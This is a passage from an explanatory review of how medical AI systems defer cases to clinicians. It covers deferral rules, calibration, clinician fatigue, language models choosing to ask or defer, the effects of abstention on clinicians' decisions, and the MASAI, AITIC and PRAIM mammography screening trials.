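| Best rule with two options | 92.0% |
| Best rule with three options | 97.5% |

The best rule with three options deferred 38.2% of cases to radiologists and made about two thirds fewer errors than always showing them the AI's output.

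There are reasons to be cautious about this striking result. A rule that used only the name of the finding, and not the image or the AI's answer, also reached 97.5%. Such a rule can do little more than assign each finding to whichever option usually handles it best. That could be very useful, since a hospital could print the list on a card, but it makes it puzzling that the two-option rule failed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two-option rule overfitted, meaning that it learned accidental patterns in a small dataset, but there is not much to overfit with only 14 findings to assign.

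Accuracy also treats a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, which the cost rule was meant to avoid. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on two larger datasets and reached 98.8% and 96.9% accuracy, again better than any reader alone. Those datasets contained no AI-assisted readings, so the team simulated the AI's answers and the assisted radiologists' answers by changing correct answers at random. The results show that the method can use differences between readers when they exist, but they are weak evidence that real radiologists differ in the same way.

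Sun and colleagues describe their study as the first to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. In May 2026, Zhan had already used the real decisions of five ophthalmologists for one of three glaucoma datasets. On that dataset, accuracy rose from 73.2% for the AI alone to 95.8% when the software deferred 49% of cases.

| | CoDoC | Zhan's glaucoma software | Deferral with guidance |
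|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in the clinician | An AI score inside a learned band | A rule trained on harm and cost, using the AI's uncertainty, image quality and eye anatomy | A rule trained on which option does best |
| What the clinician receives | The scan, without the AI's opinion | The eye image | The X-ray, with the AI's output if the rule expects it to help |
| Who answers | The usual reader or readers | One of the experts available for that case | A radiologist |
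| How fast | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| If nobody answers | Not specified | The AI's answer stands if no expert is available | Not specified |

Zhan's fallback is convenient for research but dangerous in a clinic. A hospital would instead need to hold the result or send the patient elsewhere.

### When confidence is wrong

The cost rule works only if the AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy. An AI is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an AI reports 95% confidence in 1,000 cases but is right in only 800 of them. With the original costs, the rule leaves all 1,000 to the AI because 95% is above the threshold of 88%. The AI makes 200 errors, while clinicians would have made 100. The total cost is 20,000 instead of 12,000, and no trigger has fired to reveal the problem.

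CoDoC is partly protected against misleading confidence scores because it learns from past cases how accurate the AI has been at each score. If an AI's score of 0.95 has corresponded to 80% accuracy, CoDoC can take this into account. It cannot do so when the score carries no useful information, as with the two strongest tuberculosis systems. AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so it probably would not have helped CoDoC either.

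*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states the minimum requirement for a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold never makes the remaining answers less accurate if, wherever it is set, the answers just below it are no more accurate on average than those above it. Doku admits that this amounts to requiring confidence to track accuracy, and advises checking the requirement on cases not used for training.

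Doku also finds that the reason for the uncertainty matters. A crude measure, such as the number of past observations, works well when the AI has too little data about a case. It works badly when conditions have changed, because the AI may have plenty of outdated data. In a test on film ratings that changed over time, thresholds based on the number of observations broke the requirement as often as random selection. Measuring disagreement among several models helped but did not fully solve the problem. Doku's clinical test, on patient triage, met the requirement but did not involve this kind of change.

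Medical AI often faces such changes when it moves to a new hospital. Zhan trained the underlying AI on one glaucoma dataset, and its accuracy was 88.2% on that dataset but 49.1% on another. The deferral software sent 80% of the cases in the second dataset to experts, which raised accuracy to 92.6%, though Zhan had to generate the expert decisions because the dataset contained no real ones. Targeted intervention saves little work at that rate of deferral, but the high rate is a useful warning that the AI does not suit the hospital.

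The deferral rule can also be adjusted locally. When Dvijotham and colleagues tried the AI from the English test on an American population outside its training data, its accuracy dropped. They retrained only CoDoC on local cases and left the AI unchanged. The combination then did better than either the AI or the single radiologist who normally read each scan, and they report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. A hospital would have to repeat the retraining whenever its scanners, patients or software changed.

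### When clinicians get tired

The clinician's accuracy, the other half of the cost rule, can also change, sometimes within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, where their specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a clinician's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, the threshold in the worked example falls from 88% to 78%. An AI with an 85% chance of being right should therefore defer to the clinician when they are fresh but keep the case when they are tired.

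Mou and colleagues trained deferral rules that account for the time. One version learns a separate rule for each part of the day, while another also tracks whether the clinician's recent answers were correct. They tested both on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a published study of trainees' fatigue over a working week. They measured performance by AUROC, which is 1 when a system ranks every patient with a finding above every patient without it, and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. An ordinary deferral rule scored 0.792, and the time-aware versions scored 0.837 and 0.836.

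The simpler version did just as well, so a hospital may get most of the benefit from a timetable. But Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see, so the real benefit is probably smaller. They also assumed that tiredness affects easy and hard cases equally.

Tracking individual clinicians raises further problems. The software can check whether a clinician is right only on deferred cases, so if it stops deferring to a tired clinician, it may not detect that they have recovered. The feedback could also arrive far too late, since establishing who had cancer took up to 39 months in the English mammography data. Managers would also be tempted to use a record of each clinician's errors for other purposes, and Mou and colleagues want such records used only for deferral.

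A more basic objection to handing the AI more cases as clinicians tire is that it reduces human oversight at a predictable time each day, whether or not the AI is working properly. A hospital could instead send the cases to someone who has just started a shift, or let the tired clinician take a break. If someone included these options in the calculation, the cost rule would favour either one if it raised *h* enough to offset its cost.

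### When the AI should ask first

CoDoC has to decide from a finished scan, but a language model talking to a patient can ask a question before it decides or defers.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right, so that keeping the case has an expected loss of 20 and deferring it has an expected loss of 12. Asking a question adds a loss of 1, but would raise the AI's chance of being right to 96% for half of such patients and lower it to 64% for the other half. The AI could then keep the first half, with an expected loss of 4 each, and defer the second half, with an expected loss of 12 each. Including the question, the average loss is 9, compared with 12 for deferring everyone. The question helps because it separates the patients who need a clinician from those who do not, even though the AI's average confidence stays at 80%.

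In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested whether language models can make this choice. They took 50 synthetic patient cases and showed the models 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each, which gave 200 situations. The models were not told how much evidence was hidden. Each model could diagnose the patient, defer to a clinician, or ask for one hidden item of its choice. After asking, it had to diagnose or defer.

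At least two of the three models (versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT) chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations, and in 37 of the 50 where all the evidence was shown. In those 50, Qwen still requested more evidence half the time, although none was left, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. A hospital that switched models without changing its instructions could therefore send its clinicians a very different set of patients.

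Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared the item Qwen had chosen with one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after seeing its chosen item and 57.1% of the time after a random one, a borderline statistically significant difference. When it did make a diagnosis, its accuracy was similar, at 64.8% after a chosen item and 66.7% after a random one. If anything, choosing its own questions made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis but no more accurate. This would be a flaw in a trigger, because a patient's answer could stop an escalation that was still needed.

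Adding the option to ask for more information did not make Qwen safer overall. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With all three options, it avoided 14 of the 32 errors by deferring or reaching the right diagnosis. But it made new errors in other cases, and the overall rate of wrong diagnoses fell by only one percentage point. It also failed to complete 43 of the 105 diagnoses it had previously got right. Some of these patients would have gone to a clinician unnecessarily, and others would have been left with a model requesting information that did not exist.

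These were not their developers' strongest models, and GPT ran with reasoning switched off, so newer systems may choose better. The cases were synthetic, and asking a single question from a fixed list is not much like a medical interview. The dataset gives the correct diagnosis for each case but not the correct action, so Yang and Wu could not count missed or needless escalations. That would require clinicians to judge whether the patient should have been referred in each situation.

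## What clinicians do when told that the AI abstains

Simulations like CoDoC's are reliable only if clinicians who are told that the AI has withheld its prediction make the same decisions they would make without the AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Abstention undid part of the harm from wrong predictions, but clinicians left more patients untreated than they did without AI.

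### The experiment

The patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient may have any combination of these, or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (which remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each case therefore requires three decisions, and an AI can give a prediction for one cause and abstain on another.

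The researchers used 45 real cases from a large academic hospital. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses. Clinicians read a shortened history with the examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant that the cause was likely. About three quarters of its 135 predictions were right.

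Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. In three of the other six, the AI made at least one prediction that the researchers marked as potentially harmful. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of the marked predictions but still saw the rest.

The researchers knew the right answers and chose by hand which predictions to withhold. They picked 28, of which about 90% were wrong. The remaining 107 were 91% right. As a trigger for detecting wrong predictions, this selection has a sensitivity of about 72% and a specificity of 97%. Picking by hand let the researchers study how clinicians react to abstention without also testing an abstention rule.

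Before continuing, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that a deferral meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should judge for themselves. The handoff was otherwise easy because the clinician was already looking at the case and had no time limit.

### More missed treatments

These are the results for the 28 predictions that the researchers had selected for withholding, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

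| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Needless treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Clinicians' treatment accuracy was 12 percentage points lower than without AI when they saw the predictions, and seven points lower when the predictions were withheld. The seven-point difference could be due to chance. Diagnostic accuracy, the main outcome in the registered plan, recovered almost completely. It was 63% without AI, 53% with the predictions shown and 62% with them withheld. The first version of the paper gave these figures as 66%, 56% and 64%.

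Withholding the predictions brought needless treatments back to their original level, but clinicians still missed as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They missed about 35% more than without AI, a statistically significant increase. The first version also reported 18% more missed diagnoses.

Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure. If the losses are again 100 for a missed disease and 10 for a false alarm, and half of the decisions involve a patient who has the disease, the average loss is 17.5 without AI, 23.3 with the predictions shown and 23.1 with them withheld. On those assumptions, abstaining is hardly better than showing clinicians a prediction that is usually wrong.

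The confidence intervals are wide partly because the 28 predictions came from only 23 patients, and another 23 might have been much easier or harder. Comparisons between the columns are more precise than the intervals suggest, because clinicians in all three situations judged the same predictions. Still, the increase in missed treatments was not the main registered outcome, and a second study should confirm it before anyone relies on its size.

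Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the later mistakes. But if they had simply become less inclined to treat, needless treatments should have fallen too, and they did not.

The experiment also does not show that abstention is worse than having no AI, because overall treatment accuracy was highest when the AI sometimes abstained. On the 107 predictions that everyone in the AI groups could see, accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when the AI never abstained and 83% when it sometimes did. Weighting the two sets by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73%, 75% and 77%, respectively. However, clinicians missed more treatments on the decisions where the AI abstained.

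Survey participants also cannot correct a missed treatment, whereas a doctor on a ward can start antibiotics a few hours later if the patient gets worse. Clinicians might be more careful with real patients. The study covered one condition, and about nine in ten participants worked in academic hospitals. Real abstention software would probably withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones than the study's hand-picked selection did.

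### Why abstention might discourage treatment

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations, but the experiment did not test either. Clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the AI had found nothing. The knowledge check at the start makes this less likely, but a clinician could pass it and still misinterpret an abstention five cases later.

The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the AI reports heart failure but abstains on pneumonia. The clinician may give diuretics, feel that the breathlessness is explained, and never prescribe antibiotics. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing cases in which a visible prediction was positive with cases in which every visible prediction was negative. Availability bias should cause missed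 treatments mainly in the first group, while misreading the abstention could cause them in both.

Clinicians may also have taken the message as a warning that the case was hard. Their average difficulty rating, on a scale from 1 (easiest) to 4, was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown and 1.27 with abstentions. Such doubt might explain why diagnosis recovered better than treatment, since a doctor can think pneumonia likely and still hesitate to prescribe. But all three averages were close to the easiest rating, which is surprising because clinicians often got these decisions wrong.

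Experience with AI may limit the increase in missed treatments when the AI abstains. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with abstention. Among those who had, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. However, the abstention group included only 37 experienced users, and the researchers did not test the difference because the subgroups were too small. Experienced users were also more likely to be older, male and physicians. Being a physician does not seem to explain the result, because missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

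### Other ways of handing over

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message can help. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. The researchers chose 80 photographs on which an AI had deferred and its predictions were right half the time. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both.

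People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people who were told this expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's prediction as well cancelled most of the benefit. The prediction was especially harmful on photographs the AI had got wrong, where people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

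The wildlife task had one question per photograph, so when the AI deferred, participants had no other predictions to rely on. If availability bias caused the missed treatments in the clinical study, a hospital might do better to hide all three predictions whenever the AI abstains on one. But this would also hide useful predictions. The 23 patients with withheld predictions had 41 visible ones, most of them correct, and clinicians were more accurate when they saw correct predictions. The clinical study did not test this approach, or any wording other than "the model defers to you". An obvious alternative to test would be a message adding that the condition has not been ruled out.

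Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 members of the public making personal finance decisions. Some had an AI that advised on every decision. Others were told that their AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two randomly chosen decisions they saw only "No advice available." Both groups then received advice on two final decisions.

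Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53% accepted the final advice if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often after abstentions (68% against 73%), but that difference could be chance. Abstaining seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among the self-rated experts, because those who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on. They also reported more mental effort.

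Doctors may resemble the self-rated experts, in which case an AI that sometimes abstains could keep their attention for longer. But all the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. In the clinical study, about ten of the 107 visible predictions were wrong, and a more receptive doctor might accept the wrong ones too.

The mix of deferred cases also matters. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods could defer about a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. A radiologist receiving those cases would see collapsed lungs far more often than in an ordinary queue.

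Pesenti and colleagues tested how an unbalanced queue affects people's accuracy by having 226 members of the public sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People correctly classified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when they were the majority.

This is the reverse of the mammography finding by Evans and colleagues, whose radiologists missed cancers more often when cancers were rare. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a balanced mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. If clinicians do the same, they could miss disease when most of their deferred cases are diseased, because they expect some of the patients to be healthy. Trained radiologists may be less prone to this than amateurs looking at galaxies, but the result weakens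 the earlier argument that reviewers should do better on flagged cases because errors are more common among them. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, but they did not test such a warning.

### What this does to simulated results

A simulation of the clinical experiment would have used the clinicians' 62% accuracy without AI for the withheld predictions, but their actual accuracy on those was 55%. Because only a fifth of predictions were withheld, the simulated overall accuracy would have been about 79% instead of 77%, a modest error that would still inflate the benefit over no AI by about a third. The error in missed treatments is more serious, because the simulated clinicians would have missed 31% of needed treatments on the withheld predictions, while the real clinicians missed 42%.

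The experiment also gives a rough estimate of *c*, the catch rate on flagged cases, which was missing from the earlier comparison of general review and targeted intervention. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time when they saw the faulty predictions (roughly *g*) and 55% of the time when told that the AI had abstained (roughly *c*). Targeted intervention would then leave fewer errors than general review only if the trigger's sensitivity exceeded about 91% for treatment or about 85% for diagnosis. Even the hand-picked selection had a sensitivity of only 72%.

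That calculation assumes that nobody looks at unflagged cases, but these clinicians decided every case themselves. They had no more time per case than the other group and took about as long to complete the survey. A clinician with fewer cases to review might have a higher *c*. But if the handoff provides only a message and an unassisted second look, 55% is a more realistic figure for cases this hard than the 90% in the worked example.

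*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that suppressing poor predictions could make clinicians and AI together more accurate than clinicians alone. The results held across different assumptions about how readily clinicians accept the AI's recommendations. This is a useful check on how clinicians respond to advice they can see, but it does not show how they respond when told that advice is missing.

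It would be better to measure people in both situations. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, collect decisions on each case from at least two people, one with the AI's information and one without. They estimate the chance of an error in each situation and call the difference the value of information:

value of information = chance of error without it − chance of error with it.

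Their software shows the information only where this value is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can do so, it starts with the cases where the value is highest. In two user studies, this rule did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information. The advantage varied between tasks, perhaps because people followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it.

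The method still assumes that each decision depends only on the information shown for that case. The finance experiment found that earlier abstentions can change how people respond to later advice, and the galaxy experiment found that accuracy depends on the other cases in the queue. A hospital planning to use such a rule should therefore collect its training decisions from clinicians working through a realistic queue, with the handoff message on the screen.

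## Three mammography studies

Three recent European studies, covering almost 600,000 women in total, used an AI's risk score in working breast screening programmes, whereas CoDoC's mammography results came from replaying old scans. In Sweden, the score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan. In Spain, it determined whether anyone needed to read the scan. In Germany, it triggered an alert when a radiologist cleared a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious.

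### European double reading

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray, usually of a woman with no symptoms. European programmes typically have two radiologists read each one, generally without seeing each other's opinion. When they disagree, they discuss the case or a third reader decides, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). The programme then tells the woman that her scan is clear or recalls her for further tests, such as ultrasound or a biopsy.

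The guidelines estimate that two readers find 83% of cancers and one reader finds 75%. Double reading also leads to about 22% fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening is due. Some of these grow after the scan, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20% to 30% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

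The second reading finds 37 more cancers for every 100,000 women, so each additional cancer found takes 2,700 extra readings. The accuracy estimates date from film mammography, and the guidelines note that a second reader helps less when the readers are highly experienced. Double reading has the same drawback as general review, because the second reader spends most of their time on scans with nothing wrong.

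### MASAI: choosing one reader or two

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the AI-supported group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. A radiologist therefore still read every scan, and only the second reading was targeted.

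Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. For roughly the top 1% of scores, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed for 342 women, and their scans went back to standard double reading. This fallback is sensible because a software fault leads to more human attention.

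Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI-supported group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They still found more cancers with AI support (338 against 262) and had almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers over the next two years, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women).

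The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning that it did not increase interval cancers by more than a preset margin of 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the result passed narrowly. An 18% increase, the upper end of that interval, would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes it as nonsignificant, though ecancer presents it as an effect of the AI. The trial does establish that halving the number of readers for most scans, with AI support, did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

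Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference in sensitivity. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures need some care because the AI-supported group had 420 known cancers and the other group had 355, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

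Some of the difference may be chance. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led to needless treatment. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. If the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, the next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the AI-supported group.

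### Why one reader with AI did as well as two

Radiologists in the AI-supported group had the risk score, the marks and, for the scans with the highest scores, a second reader. The trial tested these together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Besides its administrative purpose, the score was meant to influence radiologists' judgment. Evans and colleagues had found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Hernström and colleagues therefore wanted to tell radiologists how likely cancer was in the scans they were reading, so that they would raise fewer false alarms among low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones.

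The danger is that if the software gives a scan with cancer a score of 3, only one reader checks it, and that reader sees no marks and has been told to expect no cancer. Human checking is then weakest where the AI is most wrong. The interval cancer results suggest this did not happen often enough to outweigh the benefits, but it may still have happened to some women.

Radiologists often overruled the software in the highest-risk group, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues credit this with keeping false alarms down. The low recall rate also means that the software flagged many harmless findings, or that radiologists dismissed some real cancers, and the overall recall figures don't distinguish between the two.

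The radiologists may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, or about 20% more with AI. The final advantage was 29%, so radiologists must have found over 50% more cancers with AI than without it among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest a learning curve and growing trust in the software, but chance probably explains part of such a large increase.

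The trial used one AI program, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. A second reader adds least when the first is experienced, so a programme with newer radiologists may lose more by removing the second reader.

### AITIC: leaving most scans unread

The Spanish trial, AITIC, went further by treating low-risk scans as normal without any radiologist seeing them. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) compared this strategy with standard double reading in 31,301 women in Córdoba. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, and two radiologists with AI support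 read the remaining scans.

The trial was paired, meaning that it applied both strategies to every woman's scan. As in conventional screening, two radiologists read even the low-risk scans that the AI strategy would have left unread, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Their readings also revealed some of the AI's mistakes. If nobody had read these scans, any cancers in them would have stayed hidden until they caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening.

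The AI strategy would have left 19,917 scans unread and cut readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. It found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, which raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000.

Recalls also rose, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%, or about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers. The trial's margin for a relative increase in recalls was 5%, and the actual increase was 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), so the strategy was clearly worse on this measure. Women whose scans went unread could not be recalled, so radiologists must have recalled more of the women whose scans they read. They recalled about 15% of these women.

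In the trial, standard reading found 11 cancers in scans that the software had rated as low risk, or about one for every 1,800 unread scans. Finding them took nearly 40,000 readings, or about 3,600 per cancer.

The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Only standard reading found 24 of these, and only the AI strategy found another 54. In 13 of the 24 cases that the AI strategy missed, the software had sent the scan to two radiologists, who did not recall the woman. So more of the strategy's known misses happened after human reading than among the scans left unread. Some disagreement is normal, since two conventional double readings of the same scans would not find exactly the same cancers.

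These figures can be used to test the condition from the worked comparison, with cancers in place of AI errors. The software sent 241 of the 252 known cancers to radiologists, so *s* was 96%. The radiologists found 228 of those 241, so *c* was 95%. The product is 90%, compared with 79% for standard double reading, which takes the place of *g*. The true percentages are all lower, because the 252 known cancers exclude an unknown number that both strategies missed. Including those would reduce both sides of the comparison in the same proportion, so the AI strategy would stay ahead.

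The *c* here is high compared with the 55% that clinicians managed after abstentions in the respiratory experiment. Radiologists in AITIC had AI support on the scans they read and were doing their everyday task. The result shows that targeted intervention can work well with a sensitive trigger and a prepared specialist. It is weaker evidence about clinicians who are told only that the software has withheld an answer.

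Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. The workload figures suggest the software missed about one cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but a programme using both kinds of machine should probably set a separate threshold for each. With ordinary mammography, cancer detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, while both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis.

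Hospitals also need to check the threshold on their own scans. Transpara's makers calibrate it to put roughly a tenth of scans at each score, so about 70% should have scored 1 to 7. In Córdoba 63.6% did, and in Sweden only 7.2% of scans scored 10, rather than about 10%. Neither difference is alarming, but either could have made a hospital's workload quite different from what it had planned for.

### PRAIM: an alert after the radiologist decides

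*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The researchers studied a program called Vara MG, and at least one of them worked for the company that makes it. Two radiologists read each scan, and if either found it suspicious, the case went to a consensus conference that included a head radiologist.

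The software gave radiologists two kinds of help. It tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the list of scans waiting to be read. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without seeing any marks. If they judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the area of concern marked, and they had to accept or reject the alert. For the remaining scans, the software showed neither a tag nor an alert.

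This order lets a radiologist form an independent judgment before the AI can influence it. The independence isn't complete, since a radiologist can see from the list that a scan has no "normal" tag. But the software interrupts only when it strongly disagrees with a decision to clear a woman, so radiologists see few alerts. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net worked as follows:

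| Stage | Women | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% of the AI group |
| Radiologist cleared the scan and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Further tests confirmed cancer | 204 | 38% |

For many of the 1,726 women who drop out at the first step, the radiologist had presumably already marked the scan as suspicious, so no warning was needed and the safety net had not failed. About one in 11 of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, a positive predictive value that is low by everyday standards but high for screening. Of the recalls that followed these alerts, 38% found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group.

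Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. It might have found some of them anyway, because a second radiologist was reading the same scans and could have sent the woman to the consensus conference. Still, the 204 cancers make up 12% of those found in the AI group, enough to account for most of the group's higher detection rate.

The 1,156 rejected alerts are harder to interpret because each rejection either spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer undetected. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these women's outcomes after two to three years. Until then, nobody knows how many cancers radiologists dismissed after seeing an alert, so the funnel shows how many cancers the alert helped to find but not the catch rate.

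### Reading times and the scans tagged normal

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with no AI opinion, and 99 seconds on scans with a safety-net alert. The average was 39 seconds for scans tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others. The tag therefore shifted radiologists' attention towards the more suspicious scans without leaving any unread.

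In the AI group, 154,891 scans were tagged normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of the women with these scans to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905. Of those, 82 had a biopsy and 20 had cancer. Reading all the tagged scans once, at the average time, would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer. If each of the 2,233 alerts added 70 seconds to a reading, the alerts took about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes for each cancer, not counting the consensus conferences. By these estimates, radiologists found hundreds of times as many cancers per hour spent on alerts as per hour spent on scans tagged normal.

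That comparison supports leaving the tagged scans unread, and Eisemann and colleagues calculated the effect of doing so. Reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read every scan. Recalls would have fallen by 15%. But these figures were calculated afterwards, and the 20 women would have been given a clear result.

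There may also have been more than 20 cancers to find. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, compared with 0.13 per 1,000 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, as automation bias would predict. However, they recalled women whose scans were tagged normal slightly more often in the AI group than in the control group, which would be unlikely if they were clearing those scans without looking carefully. The difference in cancer detection is borderline statistically significant, and the way scans ended up in the two groups could also explain it.

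### When radiologists choose their own group

PRAIM was not randomised. A scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI-supported viewer to submit the report, and to the control group if neither did. Radiologists chose a viewer for each scan, often after seeing whether the software had tagged the scan normal.

Some radiologists read the tagged scans quickly in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the usual software had better tools for examining a suspicious scan, such as zooming in on all four images at once, and because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had made their notes in the same program. But switching moved suspicious scans into the control group, which Eisemann and colleagues call a "severe selection bias".

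An exaggerated example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the AI has no effect on what radiologists find. Among 100,000 women, 60,000 have scans tagged normal, with six cancers, and the other 40,000 have 600 cancers. Radiologists find every cancer, but they use the AI viewer for 40,000 of the scans tagged normal and 10,000 of the others. The AI group has about 154 cancers in 50,000 women, and the control group has about 452. Someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that the AI had made radiologists miss two thirds of the cancers.

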